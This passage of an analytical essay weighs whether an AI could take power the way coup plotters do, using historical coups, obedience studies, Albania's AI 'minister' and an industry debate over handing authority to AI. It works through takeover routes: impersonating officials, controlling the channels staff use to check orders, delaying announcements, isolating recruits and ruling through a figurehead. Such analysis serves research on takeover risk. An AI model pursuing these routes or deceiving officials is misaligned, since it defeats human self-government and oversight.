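They took a risk in defying Yoon and his defence minister at eleven that night, because both men might still have been in charge the next morning. In the end, obeying proved more dangerous. The Constitutional Court removed the police chief from office for sending officers to block the lawmakers (Newsday, 2025). The army chief who had served as martial law commander was sentenced to ten years in prison. Yoon was sentenced to life in prison for rebellion and had appealed by the time *South Korea's Supreme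 Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) was published.

Some of this testimony deserves caution, because officers who spoke to lawmakers or judges after the attempt failed had a strong reason to describe themselves as reluctant. The evidence of what the troops did is better than the evidence of their motives.

### What the refusals have in common

We can't infer from these cases how often staff refuse, because the cases are famous partly for the refusals. In Chile in 1973, the armed forces obeyed their commanders.

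These cases also don't show that one type of soldier is reliably harder to misuse. In Algiers, professional paratroopers carried out the coup and conscripts refused to follow it. In NPR's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024), a retired special forces commander pointed out that the troops in Seoul were all professionals, and said that whoever sent them had failed to see that they were "democratically trained citizen soldiers, not zombies".

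In all three cases, though, the people who refused had another authority to obey. The German government had fled Berlin but was still calling for a strike, de Gaulle was on television, and the South Korean parliament was meeting in the building the troops had come to close. Refusing an order is much easier when a more legitimate authority is telling people to refuse it. An AI that needed the staff's obedience would have to silence that authority or impersonate it.

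### Borrowed authority

In October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a Prussian captain's uniform and took command of about ten soldiers in Berlin. They followed him by train to the nearby town of Köpenick, where they occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor. Voigt took about 4,000 marks from the town's funds, sent the mayor to Berlin under guard and disappeared. The police caught him ten days later, and the newspapers made him famous as the Captain of Köpenick.

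The soldiers obeyed Voigt because he looked like a captain, and Köpenick's officials gave way to the soldiers, without any of them having joined a plot. But the deception lasted only an afternoon. Soon after the prisoners reached the guardhouse in Berlin, it emerged that nobody had ordered the arrests. Voigt's authority depended on people believing that he acted for the Prussian army, so it ended as soon as someone checked with the army.

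An AI could impersonate many office-holders at once. Staff who take instructions by message or telephone have no uniform to inspect, and an AI could answer their questions fluently. But it would have the same weakness as Voigt, since the real minister or general could contradict it at any time.

A deception that works on a town hall may not work on a ministry, because a larger operation gives more people a chance to check their orders. Suppose each person who receives a false order has a 2 percent chance of checking it with someone who knows the truth, and that a single check exposes the fraud. If ten people receive orders, the chance that none of them checks is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. With 100 people it falls to 13 percent, and with 200 to less than 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since the 2 percent is made up and real people don't decide independently. One colleague's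 doubts can lead a whole office to ask questions.

The calculation also assumes that people can check whether an order is genuine. If the AI controlled the channels they used to check, it could confirm its own false order. An official would then need another source, such as a colleague in the next room, a news broadcast or the text of the law. In Seoul, the military lawyers objected to what they were ordered to do, so proof that the order was genuine would not have satisfied them.

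### Whether control of computing could become a coup

Some people worry less about forged orders than about AI gaining control of the computers that a modern government runs on. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, study how AI agents could defeat a government's attempts to stop a program running on such computers, but they deny that this alone would amount to a coup. They write that "political power is not stored in a data centre" and regard control of computing as at most an enabling condition.

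Sahoo and Shenk describe two gates between control of the computers and political power, both of which depend on people. At the first, officials, commanders, operators and technology providers decide whether to comply. The second is an unconstitutional contest over the executive, in which someone must have the force and legitimacy to make a new authority effective. They say that getting through either gate requires "a human political project", meaning that some people must want to change who rules and act on that desire. In their view, AI systems could contribute to a coup but could not turn an event into one merely by coordinating with one another.

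Sahoo and Shenk use Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which requires the perpetrators to be members of the state's elite. AI agents acting alone could not carry out a coup under that definition, though it leaves open whether they could seize power.

The claim about compliance is stronger, and the historical cases support it. Kapp held the government buildings and Yoon held the presidency, but both failed because too few people would carry out their orders. Someone who controlled a government's computers might, like Kapp, issue orders that nobody followed.

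The claim about a political project is harder to assess, because Sahoo and Shenk assert it more than they argue for it, and it can't really be tested against past coups, which were all led by humans. An AI might also exploit a project that wasn't its own. A president who wanted to rule by decree could supply the project and the office, while the AI that helped had quite different aims. Or the people involved might share no project, if one was taking a bribe, another was afraid and a third was just following procedure.

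Sahoo and Shenk also describe a quieter outcome in which institutions gradually stop issuing orders that they expect the computers to reject. Everyone keeps their office and no soldier has to obey an AI, so this doesn't meet the definition of a coup. People may also never receive an order shocking enough to refuse.

### Staff who comply without choosing a side

A defender of the coup analogy could reply that deceived staff don't have to decide whether to support an AI, because they may believe they are doing their ordinary jobs for their ordinary superiors. On this view, it doesn't matter whether soldiers would knowingly obey an AI, since they wouldn't know their orders came from one.

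Sahoo and Shenk accept, citing Singh's work on Ghana, that an information system could influence whether people comply by presenting a contested situation as settled. But they also point to Turkey in 2016, where President Erdoğan kept enough channels open to dispute the plotters' claim to have won.

South Korea offers a partial test, because commanders may have misled some of the troops. NK News' *ROK army allegedly put on alert for North Korea threat* reports an opposition lawmaker's claim that a special forces unit, the 707th Special Mission Group, received a text message at 8 p.m. warning of a "serious situation regarding North Korea". The unit's commander said that General Kwak had increasingly talked about a possible North Korean provocation in Seoul and had called for drills that day, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *707 Special Task Force Commander* reports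 that he also said he did not know that the Assembly had to be allowed to keep working under martial law.

If these accounts are true, deception helped get soldiers into helicopters and to the Assembly, but it did not get them to drag out the lawmakers. At the Assembly they found politicians and a crowd of citizens, but no North Koreans, so they could no longer mistake an order to use force for ordinary work.

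Secrecy may also have slowed the operation. Kim Jong-dae, a former lawmaker, says that the special forces went on standby before 7 p.m. without being given a reason and assumed it was for training. He says the aviation unit expected a cancellation because of snow and neglected its preparations. This account, in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jong-dae*, is second-hand and differs from Won's explanation for the late helicopters, though both could be partly right.

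Even senior officers seem to have learned of the plan late. The army chief, General Park An-su, whom Yoon made martial law commander, said he first heard about martial law from the president's televised announcement (The Korea Times, 2024). Park had an obvious motive to deny knowing earlier. But plotters who hide their plans from commanders give up the chance to win them over beforehand.

Deception would have been even harder in 1920 and 1961. Millions of people learned from the German government's call for a strike and from de Gaulle's speech who was giving the illegal orders. A false order to stay at work might have kept some Berlin officials there for another day, but only if they had not heard about the strike, which was the largest in German history.

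Still, a skilled deceiver could do better than Yoon's side. The colonel refused the helicopters because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for, and an AI could have invented a convincing purpose in seconds. Yoon had also announced martial law on television before the troops arrived, which gave everyone reason to look closely at their orders. An AI could delay any announcement until the critical moves were over.

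The deceived-staff argument is strongest when the false order is to do nothing. Small groups win coups partly because most of the army stands aside, and a garrison told to stay in barracks has little reason to suspect that it is taking part in one. The military lawyers in Seoul and the conscripts in Algeria did not face such an order, so their refusals are little evidence that soldiers would disobey one. An AI might therefore keep loyal forces out of the way more easily than it could get anyone to act for it. But the garrison would probably learn what had happened within a day or so, and its officers would then have to decide whether to obey the new ruler.

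## Legitimacy, recognition and holding power afterwards

Bluffing gets a coup through its first day but soon stops working. Within a week everybody knows who holds the palace, and an officer who joined only because the coup seemed to be winning can start to wonder whether it will last.

Time can also help a new ruler. The longer the ruler stays, the more each official expects the others to keep obeying, so the expectations about one another that let the coup succeed begin to protect the ruler. Whether time helps more than it hurts depends partly on whether people think the ruler has any right to rule, and theorists have long disagreed about how much that matters.

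### Opinion, fear and divided opponents

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that because the governed always have more force, their rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". This applies even to despots. A Roman emperor could drive harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead the guards who did the driving "like men, by their opinion".

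Hume used "opinion" to mean two beliefs. One is that the government is useful, and at least as good as any other that people could easily set up. The other is that the ruler has a right to power, which people readily believe of any government that has lasted long enough. Hume treated fear as secondary. A tyrant's own body "can reach but a small way", so people who fear him really fear the others they expect to obey him. Singh's account of coups, more than 250 years later, is similar. Hume's argument assumes that the tyrant has only one body, so it applies to an AI only while the AI needs human guards.

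In the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber listed three grounds on which people accept a ruler as rightful. They may follow tradition, as subjects of an old monarchy do. They may be devoted to a leader who seems to have extraordinary personal gifts, which Weber called charisma. Or they may believe in the legality of the rules that created the ruler's office, as most modern officials do. Weber added that a ruler's staff are also motivated by pay and social standing, and by the fear of losing both.

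Many governments seem to survive without any of this. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1986 that a regime lasts when people have no organised alternative to it, whatever they think of its right to rule. Someone who detests the government but has no organised opposition to join gains little by disobeying alone.

The economist Timur Kuran explained how such a regime can look secure until the week it falls. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran imagined ten people who each join a protest once a certain share of the population is already protesting. If their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent, the first person protests alone, which makes 10 percent, and nobody else joins. But if the second person becomes slightly braver, a change no opinion poll would pick up, and their threshold drops from 20 to 10, they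 join too. That brings in the third person, and the protest grows until it includes nine of the ten.

Przeworski seems right that the general public can obey for decades without believing its government is legitimate. His argument is weaker for the police and soldiers who intimidate the public. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers deployed there did not shoot. An AI that nobody considered legitimate might still rule by preventing its opponents from organizing, but any human guards would need some reason to keep serving it.

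### What new rulers claim and what foreigners can give them

Coup leaders usually claim that the law allowed or required what they did, declare an emergency, and promise elections. They hardly ever tell the public that they rule by force. Many also borrow authority from someone who already has it. In Egypt in 2013, the army removed President Mohamed Morsi and installed the head of the constitutional court as interim president. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who had led the coup, won a presidential election the following year with about 97 percent of the vote. General Prayuth Chan-ocha, who led Thailand's 2014 coup, obtained the king's endorsement within days. He promised elections, held them in 2019 after several delays, and stayed on as prime minister until 2023.

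Some of these promises are sincere. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) give the example of Portugal, where a coup in 1974 ended a long-standing autocracy and a free election followed exactly a year later. Still, a promise of elections can help a ruler who never means to keep it, because it gives opponents a reason to wait.

Recognition by other governments brings more tangible benefits. A recognised government can get embassies and loans, sign treaties and use the money that the state keeps abroad. But it may not control the country, as Venezuela shows. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president. The Bank of England held nearly $2 billion of Venezuelan gold, and British courts kept it from the central bank of Nicolás Maduro, who was actually governing. Yet recognition never gave Guaidó control of the army or a single ministry, and his own allies voted to dissolve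 his interim government at the end of 2022.

Foreign governments also use aid as leverage, with mixed results. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center contrasts two cases of presidents who tried to keep or extend their power. After Tunisia's President Saied carried out a self-coup, the United States cut military aid slowly and only by half, too little to change anyone's calculations. In Brazil in 2022, American pressure reportedly persuaded the generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* points out that governments may also need to act before anyone can tell who has won.

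The best direct evidence on whether such reactions matter comes from *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018), a study of how long leaders last after taking power in a coup. The researchers compiled new data on leaders' time in office and measured domestic and foreign reactions with events data, which are large coded records of who did or said what to whom. They expected hostile reactions to shorten leaders' tenure. They stress that international responses had "a profound influence" on tenure, especially when they came from strong actors. They also found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations afterwards.

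A reaction can have a large effect without toppling a ruler at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a new ruler has a 1.5 percent chance of losing power in any given month. The chance of lasting five years is 0.985⁶⁰, or about 40 percent. If foreign hostility doubles the monthly risk to 3 percent, the chance of lasting five years falls to about 16 percent, even though the ruler would still have a 97 percent chance of surviving any given month.

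The link between foreign reactions and a coup leader's survival may run partly from the leader's prospects to the reaction, since governments may condemn leaders they expect to fall and keep quiet about those who look settled. But coup leaders behave as if foreign opinion matters. Flinchum (2022), in *STAYING COMPLIANT OR STAYING IN OFFICE?*, found that regimes born in coups tend to send more troops on peacekeeping missions, and that those which received hostile signals after the coup sent more than other coup-born regimes. Condemnation may also do harm. Thyne and Hitch, in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that support from democracies gives coup leaders an incentive to hold elections, whereas condemned leaders turn to authoritarian rule to survive.

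How a ruler took power also seems to affect how long they keep it. The dissertation chapter *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares leaders who entered through a coup with incumbents who overstayed through an "autocoup". It uses Cox models, which estimate how the risk of an event, here losing office, differs between groups over time. The incumbents generally lasted longer. This is unsurprising, since a president who overstays has already had years to appoint allies to the army and courts, and presidents without such allies probably never try. An AI that seized power from outside would not have had that time in office.

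Foreign governments would probably react worse to an AI that openly ruled one country than they have to any general who seized power. They would have to worry about being taken over next, and they could not be sure whom to negotiate with. Lack of recognition could therefore hinder an AI partway through a takeover, but the problem would shrink as its power spread, and a takeover of the whole world would leave no foreign government to withhold recognition.

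### Myanmar since 2021

Unlike Kapp and Yoon, Myanmar's army got through the first week without difficulty. Early on 1 February 2021, shortly before a new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and President Win Myint. Suu Kyi's party had won 396 of the 476 contested seats the previous November. By the end of the day, General Min Aung Hlaing was in charge.

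General Min Aung Hlaing justified the coup in Myanmar with the claims coup leaders usually make. The army alleged massive fraud in the election and invoked the emergency provisions of the 2008 constitution, which it had drafted itself. Those provisions let the president hand power to the commander-in-chief, so the army replaced the arrested president with the vice-president it had chosen, who then handed power to Min Aung Hlaing. The general promised an election after a year.

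Few people seem to have believed any of this. Within two days doctors and nurses at dozens of hospitals stopped work, and railway staff, bank clerks, engineers and teachers followed. By late May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 of roughly 430,000 schoolteachers for taking part, according to the Myanmar Teachers' Federation. Banks closed for weeks, and many households refused to pay their electricity bills to keep money from the army. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18 percent that year.

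The generals got some of the benefits of foreign recognition. Russia and China kept selling them weapons, but the United States froze about $1 billion of Myanmar's reserves after the new rulers tried to move the money out of New York. Myanmar's ambassador to the United Nations, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the General Assembly and refused to leave his post when the generals dismissed him. The UN committee that decides who represents each country put off its decision that December, and again in later years, so he kept the seat.

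A strike on this scale had brought down Kapp in four days, but it didn't bring down Min Aung Hlaing. Kapp had a brigade and some doubtful allies, while Myanmar's generals had a whole army that was willing to kill. The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a monitoring group, counted more than 700 deaths by mid-April 2021. Thousands of soldiers and police deserted over the following years, but no large unit changed sides. Officers had many reasons to stick together: they had trained together, lived with their families on army bases, shared in the army's businesses, and could expect little mercy if they lost.

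The refusal turned into a war as young protesters took up arms, often with training from ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. An alliance of those armies launched an offensive on 27 October 2023 and took large parts of the north-east. The generals began conscription the following February, and in August 2024 they lost a regional command headquarters for the first time. A BBC study at the end of that year found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country. The army then recovered some ground, helped by Chinese pressure on the ethnic armies along the border. When the promised election began in December 2025, nearly five years after the coup, people in dozens of townships could not vote. Suu Kyi's party had been barred, and the army's party won.

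Myanmar's generals had very little legitimacy and stayed in power anyway, which suggests that legitimacy doesn't decide everything. Their army also won the capital in a morning and then spent years losing much of the country, so a one-day seizure is poor evidence of what an AI would gain from one. The generals stayed in power because an armed force went on obeying them while almost everyone else refused. An AI could perhaps do without the doctors and teachers for as long as the generals did, but it would not start with anything resembling their officer corps.

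### Whether people would accept a machine's authority

An AI has no citizenship, holds no office, represents no constituency, and cannot own property or sign a contract as a legal person in any country. Of Weber's three grounds for legitimacy, it plainly cannot claim tradition, and it could claim legality only if some human body passed a law. Charisma is harder to rule out, since people already form strong attachments to chatbots, and an AI that cured a few diseases might inspire real devotion. But people devoted to an AI as an adviser would not necessarily accept it as a ruler.

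Several experiments have tested whether people do what a machine tells them. At the University of Manitoba, Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. Either a person or a small humanoid robot was in charge, and urged volunteers to carry on when they wanted to stop. With a person in charge, 86 percent kept going to the end, compared with 46 percent with the robot. There were only 27 volunteers, so the exact gap means little. Even so, nearly half obeyed a robot that couldn't have done anything to them.

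Other results suggest a smaller gap between people's obedience to robots and to humans. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give another person what seem to be electric shocks. With a robot as the experimenter, 90 percent followed every instruction, as many as with a human. In an evacuation experiment at Georgia Tech, Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a corridor with artificial smoke while a robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, even though half had just watched it make mistakes on the way to a meeting room.

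Workplace experiments point the other way. In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) consistently found that participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This is probably the most relevant of these findings, because someone seizing power has to give some orders that staff think are wrong.

In all of these studies, though, humans had put the machine in charge. The volunteers had agreed to take part in research at a university or through a survey company, and could reasonably assume that someone was responsible for the robot. The results are therefore decent evidence that people will obey a machine that humans have given authority, but they provide very little evidence about how people would respond to a machine that had just removed those humans.

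Survey results are mixed too. In 2021 Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the United States, about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among the Europeans, 51 percent were in favour, though 69 percent of people in Britain were against. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, a majority of American adults wanted AI to play no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country. Some of the Europeans in favour may have been expressing their dislike of politicians, since a survey answer has no consequences.

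Britain's 2024 general election offered a small test of whether people would vote to be represented by an AI. The businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising that an AI would take in constituents' views and shape how he voted in Parliament. He received 179 votes out of more than 50,000. Endacott was still the legal candidate and would have sat in Parliament himself.

### Albania's AI "minister"

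Albania has gone further than any other country in giving a machine a public title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI assistant on the government's online services portal, would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama planned to gradually hand decisions on tenders to Diella, and had speculated that summer about a future AI prime minister.

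Legally, Diella holds no powers. AI World quotes Article 2 of the president's decree of 12 September, which makes the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports the president's office's explanation that the decree appointed only the prime minister and gave him this responsibility as a specific function. When journalists asked whether the arrangement broke the constitution, President Bajram Begaj did not describe Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to Newsday (2025).

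Albania's constitution would have made it hard to formally appoint Diella as a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and that the list of 16 ministers did not include Diella. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella was deciding anything. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, described it as "just a chatbot".

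On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. A figure in traditional dress appeared on the screens, and a synthetic voice told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. Fortune (2025) reports that they suspected the government of using the program to hide corruption, so their anger was at Rama. Hardly anyone in the chamber seems to have thought that Diella itself was taking power.

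If Diella started awarding contracts, companies would probably accept its decisions, because the treasury would pay the winners and the courts would enforce the terms. Diella would then have real authority over a good deal of money, but Rama could withdraw it with a signature. If Diella defied him, no contract, court or police officer would support it. The more immediate worry is that a minister that can't be questioned or jailed is convenient for whoever controls it.

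### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026, the people building the most capable AI systems were arguing in public about whether humans should keep the final say. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases thought it should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge, even if they decided worse.

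According to Mills, supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the machine is safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and that the same may one day be true of medicine or disaster prevention. Critics answered that this reasoning leads step by step to giving up self-government. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

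Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a dictator might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposed, and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

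Amodei's distinction is sound for cars and cancer drugs, but it is less clear inside a government. Awarding a public contract is a task, and so is deciding who gets a visa or a pension. A state could automate such tasks one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and end up with AI doing most of its governing even though nobody chose that. The journalist Garrison Lovely raises a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines.

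Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to end up running institutions, whether or not they like it. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said this belief was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball detests the idea and thinks its adherents have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. The writer Ruxandra Teslo met the same resignation in San Francisco. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who did not want a benevolent AI to rule but could see no other outcome, and thought AI rule would be much better than everyone dying.

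These views come from a small and unusual group and are no guide to what soldiers or voters would accept. They still matter because people who could refuse to give AI more authority may not try if they believe refusing is pointless. The expectation that everyone else will give way, which coup plotters need a broadcast to create, can be self-fulfilling.

### Ruling through a human, or by invitation

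An AI that can't be accepted as a ruler might rule through a human president. A president with citizenship, a party and a seat at the United Nations would solve most of the problems above, and foreign governments would have somebody to recognise. But the president might one day turn the officials' loyalty against the AI, so the arrangement would depend on the AI keeping control of the president.

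The concealment would also have to last. Voigt had to fool soldiers in Berlin for only an afternoon, whereas a figurehead president would have to be convincing for years, in front of colleagues they see every day. Suspicion alone can do damage. Exaggerated rumours about Rasputin's influence over the Russian royal family helped to discredit Nicholas II with people who had been brought up to revere the tsar. But many citizens already assume that advisers write their leaders' speeches and make many of their decisions. If a president's policies were popular, the news that an AI had devised them might cause little more than a scandal.

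The other reply is that an AI wouldn't need to seize anything, because people would give it authority voluntarily. This is quite plausible, but it would not be a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition. A parliament that passes a law letting an AI set interest rates or command air defences acts legally and leaves the chief executive in office. Soldiers also don't have to guess which side will win, as they do in a coup. The record of coups is therefore no evidence of how likely or how fast such a handover would be.

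Handing power to an AI is not necessarily a takeover if people understand what they are giving away and want to give it. It becomes one if the AI gets its powers by hiding what it intends to do with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a case between these two, in which humans lose influence without any AI plotting to take it. The paper argues that states and economies have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As machines replace people in more and more roles, that need fades, and anyone who resists the change loses ground to those who don't.

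The most important feature of a handover is whether people could reverse it. An AI that accepted lawful powers and later refused to return them would be much more like a president who overstays his term than a colonel who storms the palace, and presidents who overstay tend to last longer than coup leaders. Germany's parliament gave away its authority by vote in March 1933, when it passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94 and let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was hardly free, since the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding and there were stormtroopers in the chamber. The Act was due to expire after four years, but by then the parliament contained only Nazis and their guests, who renewed it.

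## Working through people, as foreign sponsors of coups do

An AI that ruled through a human president would be in much the same position as a foreign government that secretly overthrows another country's leaders. Neither has any standing with the country's soldiers and officials, so each needs a local proxy to give orders and speak on the radio. There are good records of how such sponsors fared during the Cold War, especially for the United States.

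### Iran, Guatemala and the Bay of Pigs

In 1953 Britain and the United States wanted to remove Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had nationalised the British-owned oil industry. According to MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000), American and British officers planned the coup together and chose Fazlollah Zahedi, a retired general, to replace him. The CIA then pressed the Shah for almost three weeks before he signed one decree dismissing Mosaddegh and another appointing Zahedi. Iranians still dispute whether the constitution allowed this, but the decrees gave officers a reason to see Zahedi as the lawful prime minister and Mosaddegh as the rebel.

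The first attempt, on the night of 15 August, failed. Mosaddegh had received a warning, as the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies notes, and his troops arrested the colonel who came to deliver his dismissal. The CIA's *The First Try, Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* gives two versions of the arrest. In one, a loyal officer ran into the colonel in the street. In the other, the colonel arrived outside Mosaddegh's house at one in the morning with four truckloads of soldiers.

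The plotters had also cut telephone lines and occupied the exchange, but the phones "inexplicably continued to function", according to an account republished by the Iran Chamber Society. The army's chief of staff escaped arrest and rallied its commanders. By morning Tehran radio was announcing that the coup had failed. The Shah fled the country and most of the Iranian plotters went into hiding. On 18 August CIA headquarters told its officers in Tehran to stop, in a cable quoted in Foreign Policy's *64 Years Later, CIA Finally Releases Details of Iranian Coup*. Kermit Roosevelt, the senior CIA officer there, is said to have ignored it.

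The next day the coup succeeded. The CIA and its Iranian agents had been spreading copies of the Shah's decree, and crowds, some of them paid, marched in his support. Soldiers and police joined them, and tanks attacked Mosaddegh's house. *Zahedi Is In Definite Control* (Waller, 1953), a CIA memorandum written a day later, credits army units in two provincial towns with sending troops to help Zahedi, and adds that the province of Azerbaijan had backed the Shah from the start. Historians disagree about how much of that day the CIA caused, but it could not have created a monarch or garrisons that were already loyal to him.

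In Guatemala the following year, the sponsor's army mattered more than the proxy's. President Jacobo Árbenz had redistributed land, including some from the American-owned United Fruit Company. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel armed by the CIA, crossed the border from Honduras with about 480 men. They fought badly, and at the town of Gualán about 30 government soldiers stopped a rebel column several times their number. CIA pilots bombed towns, and a CIA radio station posing as the rebels' own reported that a large army was advancing.

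Guatemala's army could easily have beaten the invaders, but its officers feared that the United States would invade if they did. Commanders at the front told Árbenz to resign, and he did, nine days after the invasion began. The broadcasts were full of lies, but the threat of an American invasion was believable because everyone knew the United States had the troops.

The CIA tried something similar in Cuba in April 1961, with some of the same staff. About 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. Within three days Fidel Castro's forces had killed more than 100 of them and captured nearly 1,200. Castro had won power in 1959 by defeating the old army, and had replaced it with his own. His comrade Che Guevara had been in Guatemala City when Árbenz fell in 1954, and concluded that a revolution could not leave the old officers in place. Castro's police also arrested tens of thousands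 of suspected opponents around the time of the landing.

No Cuban regiment was waiting to join the exiles who landed at the Bay of Pigs. Many people blame President Kennedy for the defeat because he cancelled a second air strike, but more aircraft might only have kept the exiles on the beach for longer.

| | What the sponsor supplied | What it found already there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | A plan, money, propaganda and pressure on the Shah | A monarch, a general with a claim to office, and garrisons loyal to the Shah | Success on the second attempt |
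| Guatemala, 1954 | A small exile force, aircraft, false broadcasts and the fear of an invasion | An army unwilling to fight for its president | The president resigned after nine days |
| Cuba, 1961 | Training, weapons, ships and some aircraft | Opponents with no support inside the army | Defeat within three days |

An AI might well be able to supply a plan, money and propaganda. But in Iran and Guatemala, the sponsor also relied on divisions inside the state that it had not created. In Cuba it found no such divisions, and its proxies lost quickly despite having far more military help than Zahedi got in Iran.

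### How often covert sponsors succeed

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled a list of every known American attempt to change a foreign government during the Cold War. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, counts 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989, against only six open ones. In 25 of the 64, or 39 percent, the people whom the United States backed came to power. The rate depended heavily on the method:

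| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Backing a party or candidate in an election | 16 | 12 |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 |
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 |

These figures add up to more than 64 because some operations used several methods. In Guatemala, for example, the CIA both supported armed exiles and encouraged a coup.

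Sponsored coups succeeded 69 percent of the time, but this figure may overstate how much an AI could achieve by acting through others. O'Rourke counts an operation as a success if the favoured side won, whether or not American help made the difference. She points out that the effect of that help is most doubtful for coups and elections, the two methods with the best records. A general who already commands the capital's garrison may need only a foreign sponsor's promise not to object. Armed dissidents needed much more help and nearly always lost.

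A coup was also possible only where the United States could find a willing collaborator. A reviewer in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) cites O'Rourke's argument that governments attempt regime change only when they see "a plausible domestic political alternative" to the leaders they want to remove. The count therefore mostly excludes countries where no one like Zahedi was available. A sponsor that chose targets without considering whether it had a collaborator there would presumably succeed much less often.

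The choice of country mattered too. American operations succeeded against 69.6 percent of the US allies they targeted, 42.9 percent of non-aligned states, and 10.3 percent of Soviet allies. Security services in the Soviet bloc were constantly looking for conspirators, whereas in allied countries American agents could travel freely and meet influential politicians without attracting attention. AI systems already have something like this access wherever officials use them at work.

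Secrecy gets harder as a conspiracy grows. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these operations, estimated that an anti-Soviet cell of ten people had a 50 percent chance of containing an informer. If every member adds the same independent risk, a group of 20 has a 75 percent chance of containing one, and a group of 50 has a 97 percent chance.

An AI could reduce this risk by dealing with each recruit separately, so that an informer could expose only their own part of the plot. It has the time and attention to do this with hundreds of people. But a coup depends on what officers expect other officers to do. Fifty officers recruited separately can't reassure one another, and each has only the AI's word that the other 49 exist.

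### Why installed leaders drift from their sponsors

A sponsor that puts a proxy in office can't be sure the proxy will obey. Downes and O'Rourke argue that a leader installed from abroad answers to "two masters", the sponsor and the leader's own citizens, who often want opposite things. A leader who pleases the sponsor risks revolt at home, while pleasing the citizens risks becoming the sponsor's next target. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) explains that Alexander Downes develops this argument in a book and calls it the problem of competing principals. In economics, a principal is someone for whom another person is supposed to act.

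The pressures on a government outlast the people in it. If a prime minister refused to give up an oil industry because voters would be furious, the next one will face the same voters. The Shah owed his throne partly to the CIA, yet in December 1973 he led the oil-exporting countries in more than doubling the price of oil, which badly hurt the American economy.

In 1997 Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila overthrow the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko, and Rwandan officers then held senior posts in Kabila's army. Many Congolese saw Kabila as a foreign puppet. In July 1998 he ordered the Rwandan troops to leave, and within days Rwanda was backing a new rebellion against him.

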